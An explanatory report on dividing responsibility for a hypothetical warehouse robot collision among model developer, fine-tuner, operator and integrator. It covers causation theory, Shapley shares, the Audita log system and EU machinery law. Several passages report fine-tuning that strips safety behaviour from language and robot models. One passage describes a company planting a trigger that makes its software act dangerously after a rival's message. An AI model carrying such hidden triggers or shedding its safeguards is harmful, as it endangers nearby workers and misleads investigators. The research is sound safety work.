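Robotics researchers use these scores to choose training data. *CUPID* (2025) scores each completed task as 1 and each failure as −1, then estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the results. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models with billions of weights and cuts the computation from 8,054.6 to 25.7 hours of GPU time.

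In six tasks, real robots trained on the best-scoring two-thirds of the demonstrations succeeded 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when trained on all of them and 50 per cent when trained on a random two-thirds. Each figure comes from 150 trials, so the gain over the full set could be chance, but the gain over random selection is unlikely to be. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selected from simulated demonstrations and raised success on three real tasks by 65, 35 and 80 percentage points over using them all.

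Investigators could adapt the method by scoring contact with a person instead of task failure. It would then rank recordings by how much they raised the chance of contact, and investigators could tell from the files whether each recording came from the developer or the fine-tuner. But explaining a single movement is harder than finding a good training set.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the explanation using small language models. They removed every sentence containing a certain grammatical feature or fact from the training data, and confirmed that a model trained without those sentences had not learned that feature or fact. Then they checked whether influence functions could find the sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the feature or fact. In the warehouse case, a high-scoring recording might show the robot passing the same shelves at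 a safe speed.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which it rarely does in large networks, and scores for single examples can miss the effect of a group. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that, in recent studies of language models, the estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when researchers actually remove or reweight the data. *f-INE* (2025) found that merely shuffling the training data caused large changes in the scores.

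Scores that are sensitive to the training run are less of a problem after an accident, because only one trained model matters. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tests a method that calculates scores for a particular run and checks them by retraining from a saved state with the data in the same order. Even then, the scores' validity depends on how the model was trained. Recordings with high scores are best treated as possible causes, which engineers can test by retraining without those recordings and repeating the swap test.

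Influence functions also score only the recordings in the training set. The fine-tuner's mistake may have been to include no examples of slowing down for a person. Every fast recording might be harmless by itself, and the scores would not show that slow ones were missing.

### Before and after fine-tuning

A more direct check is to show the base model and the fine-tuned model the same images from the accident and compare the movements they produce. If only the fine-tuned model moves fast, the fine-tuning is the likely source of the speed. The comparison fails if the base model cannot control that type of robot. Investigators can always subtract one model's weights from the other's when the two have the same structure, but a list of changed numbers does not show what the changes do.

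Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises the best-known comparison of this kind, which dates from 2023 and concerns chatbots. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, overrode many of its safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened them, but less.

Later work found similar effects in models that process images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on racist comments about photographs of faces, then asked it about unrelated pictures. Another AI model scored how harmful the answers were from 0 to 100, keeping the worst of three answers to each question. The score was 1.4 before fine-tuning, 39 when a tenth of the new data was harmful and 71 when all of it was. The model trained only on harmful data scored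 41 on questions without pictures, so a fine-tuner who tests a robot's model with text alone could miss much of the damage.

Fine-tuning a robot's model on harmless data can still make the robot more dangerous. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four VLA models only on safe tasks, then tested them on matching pairs of safe and dangerous tasks, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a hob. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed the dangerous ones more often, and the same happened on a real robot arm.

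The result fits the warehouse case, because the fine-tuner taught the robot a useful skill but nothing about when not to use it. The team also added examples of refusing to the training data, but where safe and dangerous scenes looked or sounded alike, the models relied on superficial patterns instead of recognising the danger.

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained models that locate objects in images to refuse harmful requests. After training, the models refused 97.2 per cent of requests that would harm people, but only 59.0 per cent of those that would harm the robot and 64.0 per cent of those that would damage property. It would therefore be wrong to presume that the fine-tuner made a robot more dangerous. Whether the law treats a fine-tuner as responsible for the whole model is a separate question.

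### What the network registered

Interpretability research examines the activity inside a network, which could help establish whether the robot's model registered the worker at all when its outputs don't settle this. Researchers train a simple program, called a probe, to read a particular fact from that activity. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes could read the link between instruction and scene more than 99 per cent of the time, and the fault lay later, in the part of the network that produces movements. A similar finding in the warehouse would be evidence against the explanation that the model never saw the worker. It would not show which company's training broke the connection between seeing the worker and slowing down, because the developer and the fine-tuner both trained the same weights.

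Comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning is even harder. One common technique breaks the activity down into separate features, but it produces a different set for each model, so the features of the two models do not correspond. Gulati and Raval found that ten directions captured 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in their fine-tuned model's activity during harmful answers. But they calculated this from the fine-tuned model alone, and its activity during ordinary answers might be just as concentrated in a few directions.

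Investigators may not need to examine the model's internal activity. When Sobolewski and colleagues gave their method the robot model's internal activity instead of features of the camera image, its estimates did not improve and were often worse. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) also argues for changing the model's inputs during a run and tracking the consequences, because internal features alone do not show when an input matters to the outcome. This is a reason for investigators to spend their budget on replays first.

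### Which base model is in the robot?

All these comparisons require investigators to know which base model the fine-tuner started from. If the records are missing or wrong, a provenance test can help identify it. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes the usual situation, in which the owner of a base model has full access to that model but can only send questions to the suspect product and read the replies.

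Model labels are not always reliable. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model's behaviour carries traces of the order in which another model saw its training data. One public model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, showed no significant trace of the data named in its label. It did match a different version of the data, and the probability of such a close match by chance is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰, so the label is probably wrong. Yet *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for several generations of a model's ancestors, measures its accuracy by treating the base model declared on Hugging Face as correct.

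Researchers also disagree about when one model descends from another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, not just its design. *Stemma* (2026), a test with 14 source models and look-alikes of different origin, also counts distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs and need not share any of its weights. If a robot's model learned from another developer's model only through its outputs, it would count as a descendant only under *Stemma*'s definition.

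These tests are for language models. A robot model that outputs only movements produces no text to examine, so investigators would probably need access to its weights to compare them directly with those of the suspected base model.

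## How can each contribution be measured?

The swap test gives eight collision counts, but these don't show how much each fault contributed. The reductions from repairing the fine-tuning, the prompt and the controller setting separately add up to 1,800 collisions, although only 800 occurred. To divide the 800, investigators need a definition of a cause that still works when faults overlap, and a rule for how much each cause counts. Lawyers, computer scientists and economists have proposed several definitions and rules, which can give different answers for the same accident.

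### Causes that the but-for test misses

The but-for test treats neither of two faults as a cause if each alone would have caused the harm. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) gives the example of two campers who each leave a fire burning. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone.

Legal scholars answer with the NESS test, which Richard Wright developed from an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events and conditions that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without that event. Each camper's fire forms such a set with the dry forest, so each camper is a cause.

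The test also covers people whose acts are too weak to cause the harm alone. In an example from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law on compensation for injuries, three people lean on a parked car and send it over an edge. Any two would have been enough, so no one person was necessary, but each was a necessary member of a pair that could have moved the car.

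In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) objects that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. His example is a woman who drinks poisoned tea but dies from a gunshot before the poison works. The poison and the drinking look like a sufficient set, which would make the poisoner a cause of her death. Wright adds the condition that she was still alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that the tea was just as sufficient without this condition, since she dies either way, and asks whether one must also add that she had no immunity and received no antidote.

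### Actual causation and degree of responsibility

Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, define causes using equations instead. A causal model lists variables, such as whether a command arrived, and each equation shows how one variable depends on others. An event is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables under which changing the event would have prevented the harm. With the event left as it was, the harm must still occur under all or part of that setting, even if we put any of the remaining variables back to their real values.
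3. The event contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the but-for test, except that we may change other facts before applying it. Its second sentence limits these changes so that we don't count something as a cause when it played no part in the real event.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* turns this yes-or-no answer into a number. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each supporter has a degree of 1/6, because five others must switch before that supporter's vote decides the result. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1.

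Three invented cases illustrate how the definition applies to robots. In the first, a planner and a fleet-management program order a robot to speed up at the same moment, and either order is enough to make it hit a worker. If A and B equal 1 when the orders arrive, the harm is H = max(A, B). Removing A alone would not prevent the harm, but once B is removed, A decides the outcome, so A is a cause with k = 1 and a degree of one half. The same is true of B. If the robot had needed both orders to reach a dangerous speed, each order would have a degree of 1.

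In another accident, the planner's order swings the robot's arm into the worker. The fleet program's order arrives half a second later and would have caused the same blow, but the arm has already struck. Under the but-for test, the planner's order is not a cause, because the later order would have done the same harm. Halpern and Pearl's definition correctly counts it as a cause if the model includes a variable for whether the later order moved the arm. The later order did not move the arm, so if we keep that variable at its actual value and remove the planner's order, no blow follows. The later order therefore gets a score of 0. The planner's order gets 1 if we accept a scenario in which the later order arrives and does nothing, or one half if we find that too far-fetched and remove the later order instead. If the log omitted the motor commands, we couldn't tell which order moved the arm,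 and both would get one half, as in the first case.

In the third case, a scanner reports a worker, but the supervising program fails to send the halt it should, and the robot continues with an ordinary order to fetch a box. Either sending the halt or not giving the order would have prevented the injury, so the missing halt and the order each get 1.

If omissions count as causes, we need a way to limit them, because everyone else in the warehouse also failed to halt the robot. Halpern gives the example of a hospital patient whose doctor forgets to treat him, while 99 other doctors don't treat him either. He ranks situations by how normal they are and considers only changes that lead to a situation at least as normal as the real one. Doctors normally treat their own patients and leave other doctors' patients alone, so only the forgetful doctor is a cause. But Halpern concedes that a modeller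 could make any causal claim false by choosing the ranking. For a robot, the ranking depends largely on who had a duty to stop it, which engineers can't settle alone.

The result also depends on which values each factor is allowed to take. In an example Halpern takes from Wright, two factories discharge 15 and 13 units of waste, and 14 units are enough to do harm. The second factory is not a cause if the first can only discharge 15 units or none, but it is a cause if the first could also have discharged 4, because those 4 units would do harm only when added to the second factory's 13. The warehouse table has only faulty and reference settings, so a test with an intermediate speed limit might show a contribution that is missing from the table.

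In the warehouse case, the degrees of responsibility are all high. If the engineers used the same 1,000 variations for every robot, repairing the fine-tuning would have prevented at least 700 of the 800 collisions. The fine-tuning's degree of responsibility is 1 in each of those, so its average over the 800 is at least 0.875. The average is at least 0.75 for the prompt and at least 0.625 for the controller setting. These minimums already add up to 2.25, and shares of a bill must add up to 1, so a court could not use the degrees as shares.

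### Sharing out the collisions

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does add up. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could be added. For contributor i among n contributors, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S without i, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the result it produces. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In the warehouse, v(S) is the number of collisions when the faults in S are present and the other layers are reference versions. Three faults can be added in six orders.

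| Order in which the faults are added | Fine-tuning adds | Prompt adds | Controller setting adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, prompt, controller | 80 | 200 | 500 |
| Fine-tuning, controller, prompt | 80 | 600 | 100 |
| Prompt, fine-tuning, controller | 240 | 40 | 500 |
| Prompt, controller, fine-tuning | 700 | 40 | 40 |
| Controller, fine-tuning, prompt | 160 | 600 | 20 |
| Controller, prompt, fine-tuning | 700 | 60 | 20 |
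| Average | 327 | 257 | 197 |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to 780, which is the 800 collisions minus the safest robot's 20. The fine-tuning accounts for about 42 per cent of the 780, the prompt for 33 per cent and the controller setting for 25 per cent.

Sorting the collisions by the faults that produce them gives the same result. The fine-tuning and the prompt together add 160 collisions beyond those that each adds by itself. The fine-tuning and the controller setting together add 80 in the same way, and the prompt and the controller setting add 20. The remaining 380 occur only when all three faults are present. A fault's Shapley value is the number of collisions it adds by itself plus an equal share of each joint amount it contributes to.

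With this method, each additional layer doubles the number of robots to test. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) gives weights that equal a Shapley value and are quick to compute, but only for losses that spread through a network. A swap table doesn't have that network structure, so the weights can't be used here.

### What the 20 remaining collisions leave open

Because the engineers never varied the base model, any collision that needed both the base model and the fast recordings counts entirely towards the other layers. The developer therefore cannot use these results to show that its base model accounts for at most 20 of the 800 collisions, or 2.5 per cent.

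At one extreme, a corrected base model would have avoided every collision, whatever the other three layers did. The Shapley calculation with four contributors would then give the base model the largest share, 272 of the 800, with 215 for the fine-tuning, 175 for the prompt and 138 for the controller setting. At the other extreme, correcting the base model would have made no difference, and its share would be zero. The existing table is consistent with both results and with anything in between.

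Leaving the 20 collisions out of the formula does not mean that nobody is responsible for them. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the baseline differently. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so a crash is certain. If both had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6, leaving a crash risk of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib assign 0.64 to the first car, 0.24 to the second, and the unavoidable 0.12 to neither.

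Mu and Najib's baseline is the lowest risk the parties could have achieved together. The warehouse baseline is only what happened with one set of reference versions, and a better base model or a prompt telling the robot to stop for people might have lowered it. Mu and Najib's rule also gives the larger share of responsibility to the car with the better chance of stopping, because it gave up the better chance of preventing the crash. On that reasoning, building a good controller would not reduce the share of an integrator whose speed limit could have prevented most collisions.

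### Why economists like Shapley shares

Ferey and Dehez argue that a wrongdoer can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it, and that the Shapley value measures this contribution consistently with the NESS test. In the parked car example, the Shapley value assigns each of the three people a third, whereas their degrees of responsibility are one half each and add up to 1.5. They suggest using the shares as a benchmark when one wrongdoer has paid the victim in full and claims money back from the others. An injured worker would then not have to wait while experts argue about the replays.

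The rule also has properties that most people would want in a division of damages. Contributors who always add the same amount pay the same, a contributor who never changes the outcome pays nothing, and the shares add up to the amount in dispute. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, also ask which divisions leave no group of wrongdoers with grounds to object. In the warehouse, no company or pair of companies pays for more collisions than fixing its faults would have prevented, or for fewer than its faults alone would have caused.

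The but-for test can also weaken incentives to take care. When it clears two careless companies, neither has much reason to become careful while the other stays careless. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, find that the test can lead to such inefficient outcomes. When the parties act simultaneously, the NESS test and the Shapley value both give them the right incentives, and Lando and Schweizer see reasons to prefer the Shapley value. This result may not apply to the companies behind a robot, because they act one after another. A fine-tuner can inspect the base model before using it, and an integrator can test the fine-tuned model.

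### Causal weight is not fault

The fine-tuner has the largest Shapley share and the integrator the smallest, yet it is easier to call the integrator careless than the fine-tuner. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that methods based on Shapley values and actual causation tend to blame whoever contributes most. They prefer to judge each party by what it should have known.

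A weighted Shapley value can add fault back into the calculation by splitting each joint amount in proportion to the parties' weights instead of equally. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that this corresponds to the Restatement's two steps, which divide damage first by causation and then by responsibility. If a court gave the integrator's misconduct twice the weight of the others', the integrator's share of the warehouse collisions would rise from 197 to 277. The fine-tuner's share would be 282 and the operator's 222.

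But giving a blameless company a weight of zero would not clear it. The fine-tuner would still answer for the 80 collisions that its recordings add on their own. A court applying negligence law would first have to decide whether the fine-tuner was careless, and leave it out of the division if it was not. Neither the formula nor the replays can supply the weights, and how courts choose percentages is a separate matter.

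Chockler and Halpern account for what a party knew with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the party's expected degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which, the person who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of one tenth. Halpern notes that a court may ask what the party should have believed, rather than what it did believe. For a fine-tuner, the court would ask how likely it should have seemed that the robot would work near people with a controller that did not slow it down.

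Qi, Schölkopf and Jin consider an AI system that can ask a person for help. They hold both the system and the designer of its help function responsible for failing to ask, even if the person would have made the same mistake. This is a sensible design standard, but negligence law would usually reject it as a basis for damages. In *Barnett*, for example, the hospital did not have to pay because its careless treatment made no difference to the outcome.

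### Audita: a sealed log and a graded verdict

All these calculations need reliable facts, but after an accident each company has a motive to dispute the log. Audita, a system from August 2026, both protects the log and calculates responsibility. Du and Chen (2026) designed it for groups of software agents, robots and human supervisors that send each other commands.

Each message contains its author's name, its content, the earlier messages it acts on, its intended effect, and a digital signature. When a controller's message cites a planner's command, it records that the controller acted because of that command. A recorder collects the messages over a fixed period and computes a short code from them, which no longer matches if anyone alters a message. It links each code to the previous one, and the vendor, operator, insurer and regulator can all hold copies. If someone deletes a message,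 the gap and the author's name remain visible.

The investigator then defines the harm as a condition in the record, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a person. Audita traces the citations backwards and applies what Du and Chen call a production gate, which removes every command whose intended effect never happened or never contributed to the harm, such as the late order in the second small case.

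Audita grades the remaining messages with a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition. This version keeps the other facts as they were and looks for the smallest set of messages whose joint removal prevents the harm. If the set has two messages, each gets a grade of one half. A required message that nobody sent also counts as a variable. Audita then replays the incident without the suspected cause and reports it only if the risk falls by at least a preset margin.

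The verdict records separately which duties each party had, whether it breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm followed. It can therefore show that a supervisor broke a rule without affecting the accident, or that a robot's movement caused an injury although its controller followed every rule. It also marks parties that only passed on someone else's command.

### How well Audita assigns responsibility

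Du and Chen first tested Audita on language-model agents that solved school maths problems together. A planner divided each problem, three solvers worked on it, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen planted some faults and measured the total gap between the degrees of responsibility each method assigned and the correct ones. They also built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents with known causes. The table shows the errors, and the CulpaBench figures are averages over five types of incident.

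| Method | Error on maths problems | Error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Language model judging the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Replays with one change at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |

The score of 0.159 is for a version without access to the correct answers to the maths problems. A version with access scored slightly worse, at 0.170, because it also assigned responsibility to solvers that had followed their rules but made a mistake. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were both responsible, so a method that names only one responsible component would nearly always have missed another.

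These comparisons favour Audita to some extent, because Du and Chen define the correct answer as the same quantity Audita calculates, a degree of responsibility limited to parties that breached a duty. The Shapley value measures something else and ignores duties, yet it had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111) when a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played the agents. Audita's perfect score on CulpaBench, where separate code computed the correct answers, shows that the program applies its definition correctly, but not that the definition is the right one for a court.

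CulpaBench draws on 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from American workplace-safety agencies. Eleven involved a missing safeguard, such as an absent supervisor, and another seven involved a robot that started unexpectedly during maintenance. None involved two causes that were each enough to produce the accident alone, so Du and Chen took that pattern from legal theory. When a recorded accident involved several failures, they caused it only in combination, as they do in most of the warehouse collisions.

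The most useful test for a company facing an accusation involved 300 accidents that nobody had caused. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, while language models named a culprit every time, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none". In another 74 incidents, a worker entered a robot's area for maintenance and nobody sent the required halt. Audita attributed these only to the missing halt. The language models blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs unless the list of suspects included the party that should have sent the halt. An insurer that gives a chatbot a robot's log and asks who was at fault should therefore expect it to name someone, even if nobody was at fault.

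Audita's verdict depends heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed the duty standard but not the facts of the incidents, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. The warehouse fine-tuner is in breach if the list requires a fine-tuner to include recordings of slowing down near people, and is only involved if it doesn't. Companies that agree on such a list before an accident settle much of their dispute in advance, without the injured worker having a say.

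### What Audita assumes

Exact replay requires fixed model weights, fixed random seeds and software that runs one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. Running several at once can change how the computer rounds numbers, which can change the result. If a robot uses a model on a supplier's cloud service, Audita has to repeat the replays and report a statistical estimate instead.

Audita loses its advantage over a language model when it cannot replay the failure. Who&When is a benchmark of 184 logs from failed teams of software agents, none of which can be rerun. The best published method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in 14.2 per cent. A reduced version of Audita that only reads the logs found the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for the language-model judges that Du and Chen ran. For a damaged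 robot with no working simulator, Audita's signed record would still help, but its grades would be no more reliable than a language model's.

Audita also assumes that all influence between the parties goes through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination outside the record, Audita failed to detect 0.157 of the responsibility, but it did not shift that share to innocent parties in any of 1,200 trials. In a warehouse, the unrecorded influence could be a phone call in which a manager tells the operator's staff to rewrite the prompt.

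The third assumption is that nobody steals a signing key, because a signature proves only which key someone used. Audita does allow for a dishonest company with a valid key, which could program its software to act dangerously only after receiving a rival's harmless message. That would make the message a but-for cause of the harm. In 600 simulated attacks, the innocent party's degree of responsibility rose to 1, but Audita never classified that party as culpable, because it had breached no duty. This would not protect the innocent party against a strict-liability claim, which requires no breach.

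Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on physical robots. Their simulated factory updates positions every tenth of a second, but the contact forces when an arm presses on a person are hard to simulate. Computing time is a smaller problem for the warehouse, since a query takes about a second with eight possible causes and about a minute with fourteen.

### One message, several companies

Audita works on messages, and each message has one signer. The warehouse robot's model sends a request for a fast movement as a single message. The developer and the fine-tuner both shaped the weights that produced this message, but they did so before the accident and sent no commands during it. A replay without the message removes both companies' contributions at once, so Audita can grade the model as a whole but cannot split the grade between them.

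Recording each model release as a signed message would prove which version each company delivered. It would not solve this problem, though, because removing one company's release may leave no working robot to compare. To split the grade, investigators would have to return to the swap test and its difficulties with the base model.

The signature could even identify the wrong company. The integrator installs the model on the robot, so the key that signs the model's messages will often be the integrator's. Audita would then record the integrator as the author of the fast movement, although two other companies trained the model to make it.

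## Which EU safety rules bind each company?

For robots sold in the EU, safety law supplies part of the list of duties that Audita needs. The integrator has to make the whole robot safe, and the operator has to protect its workers. The developer and the fine-tuner have far fewer duties, because in July 2026 the EU took machinery out of most of the AI Act, including the rules that would have made model suppliers share what they know. Whether an injured worker receives compensation depends on liability law instead.

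### Who is the provider, and what must others hand over?

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems. These include certain regulated products and their safety components (Article 6(1)) and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing between job applicants (Article 6(2)). The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It must manage the system's risks, document it and put it through an assessment. The deployer, which uses the system, has lighter duties under Article 26, such as following the instructions.

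When several companies shape one system, Article 25 of the AI Act determines which one is the provider. Under the current wording, as given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

Suppose a developer sells an AI system for fetching laboratory supplies, and a robot maker adapts it to hand instruments to a surgeon in a way that makes it high-risk. The robot maker then replaces the developer as the provider of that system. The developer must still help the robot maker comply by supplying adequate technical documentation, warning of known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, including for testing. Such access could also help after an accident, since a swap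 test of the base model depends on the developer's cooperation.

The developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Google DeepMind's ban on using its planner for safety-critical work might be enough, although the company also promotes these models for robots that work alongside people. On the related question of classification, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a ban in the terms and conditions does not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the provider's marketing encourages high-risk uses. Such marketing should also count against a developer that wants to withhold its documentation.

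Companies that supply a model or other component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the provider on what information, technical access and other help they will give. The opt-out does not cover this agreement. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Once these rules apply, a large company that breaks the handover or agreement duties risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

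### Why these rules do not reach industrial robots

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to AI in Section A products. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, most duties have to come from the product law instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

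Under Article 2(2), only a few provisions of the Act now apply to high-risk AI in machinery. Article 6(1) still determines which systems are high-risk. Article 60a lets member states permit tests in real conditions, and Articles 102 to 112 mainly amend other laws and deal with transition and review. Three other articles, on supervised test environments, apply only once machinery law contains the high-risk requirements. Article 25 and the ordinary duties of providers and deployers do not apply.

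*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is meant to take over. The Commission must add AI requirements to its Annex III through delegated acts, detailed rules that the Commission adopts and Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which covers risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect the AI Act's Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (keeping logs), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (reporting serious incidents).

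Articles 25 and 26 are not on that list. Read literally, the new rules could require an integrator to document a model's training data without requiring the developer to disclose that data. The Commission might try to close this gap, but its power extends only to Annex III, which governs how manufacturers design and construct machines. A duty on developers to open their models to other companies would fit poorly there.

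Integrators will probably have to obtain the information by contract, and a small integrator may have little bargaining power against a large developer. A broader reading is possible, because the Commission must ensure protection consistent with the AI Act, and an integrator can hardly assess data it has never seen.

Omitting Article 26 affects which logs must be kept as evidence. Article 19 covers logs under the provider's control, while Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs under their control for at least six months. If the warehouse robot's logs are on the operator's server, the listed articles may not require anyone to keep them, although the Machinery Regulation has some logging rules.

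Article 2(2) limits the Act only for high-risk systems. Oddly, this means that the Act's general provisions, such as the duty to support staff's understanding of AI, apply to a robot only if its AI is not high-risk.

### The reasons for the move and the unions' reply

The European Union justified the move by citing possible overlaps between the two laws, the specific nature of machinery and the need for simpler rules. It also said that protection should remain consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational risks, explains the practical benefit in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026): a manufacturer should not have to assess an anti-collision system under one law and then the complete machine under another. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, but cautions that the result depends on the delegated acts.

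The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and that nobody knows how fully its safeguards will be carried over into the Machinery Regulation.

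They are right about duplication. The amending regulation's own preamble describes the AI Act's requirements as complementing product law without duplicating it, and lists three articles that let companies combine the two sets of procedures. Their complaint about a legal limbo until August 2028 is weaker, because the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for all Annex I products to that date. Leaving machinery in Section A would therefore not have protected workers any sooner.

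They also overstate their case when they write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, since it already requires outside assessment of some learned safety functions. Their fear that the transfer will be diluted is more plausible, because two of the articles most relevant to sharing responsibility are not on the list.

### Does the robot's model count as a safety component?

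The future requirements will apply only to high-risk AI, and whether a robot's model is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a safety component. Under the AI Act, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The July amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

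In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published before the amendment, an example of the first kind is a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop. An example of the second kind is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance more efficient. It has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could start a fire or produce carbon monoxide. The Commission notes in the general part of the guidelines that they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

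A vision-language-action (VLA) model resembles the gas example. Its purpose is to move boxes, and whether its failure endangers anyone depends on the rest of the machine. If a laser scanner and a conventional controller reliably stop the arm whatever the model outputs, the integrator has a good argument that the model is not a safety component. The warehouse integrator can't argue this, because the controller did not make the model's errors harmless. In the swap test, the robot still hit the worker in many replays with the correct speed limit.

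But a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment. The European Commission interprets this as covering machines on two lists in the Machinery Regulation. An independent testing body must always be involved for machines on one list, while manufacturers may assess machines on the other themselves if they follow official standards throughout. Ordinary industrial robots are on neither list, but a robot comes under the stricter one if it has a built-in safety function that relies on "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

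| What keeps the robot from hitting people | Is the model a safety component under the AI Act? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The learned model detects people and stops the arm | Yes, because of its purpose | Yes, if it counts as self-evolving |
| A scanner and controller that work whatever the model puts out | Probably not | No |
| A scanner and controller that leave gaps | Yes, because its failure endangers people | Probably not, because the robot is on neither list |

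The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". An integrator could argue that a model with fixed weights does not evolve while the robot works, and the regulation's reference to a machine's "learning phase" gives this argument some support. But the wording around "self-evolving" refers to machine learning in general, and a model that receives newly trained weights every month does change.

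If the warehouse integrator relied only on its conventional controller to protect people, the robot belongs in the last row, and even the 2028 rules would probably not apply to its model. An integrator that adds a learned person detector as a second layer of protection could need an outside assessment that is not required of the integrator that set the speed limit badly.

### What the integrator must do

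The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Its main duties fall on the manufacturer, which is the company that makes a machine, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. For the warehouse robot, that is the integrator. An operator that builds a robot for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A robot arm sold before it can perform a specific application is "partly completed machinery", and its maker must supply assembly instructions and documentation to whoever completes it.

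A model developer would be a manufacturer if it separately sold software designed to protect people, such as a learned person detector. A VLA will usually fall outside this definition, which is narrower than the AI Act's and excludes components that the machine needs to function.

The manufacturer must assess the risks of the complete machine, including foreseeable misuse, and design it accordingly. It must prepare technical documentation, keep it for at least ten years and sign a declaration that makes it responsible for compliance. If it later has reason to believe that the machine does not comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall the machine. As the manufacturer, the integrator is responsible to the authorities for the machine's compliance even if another company trained the model.

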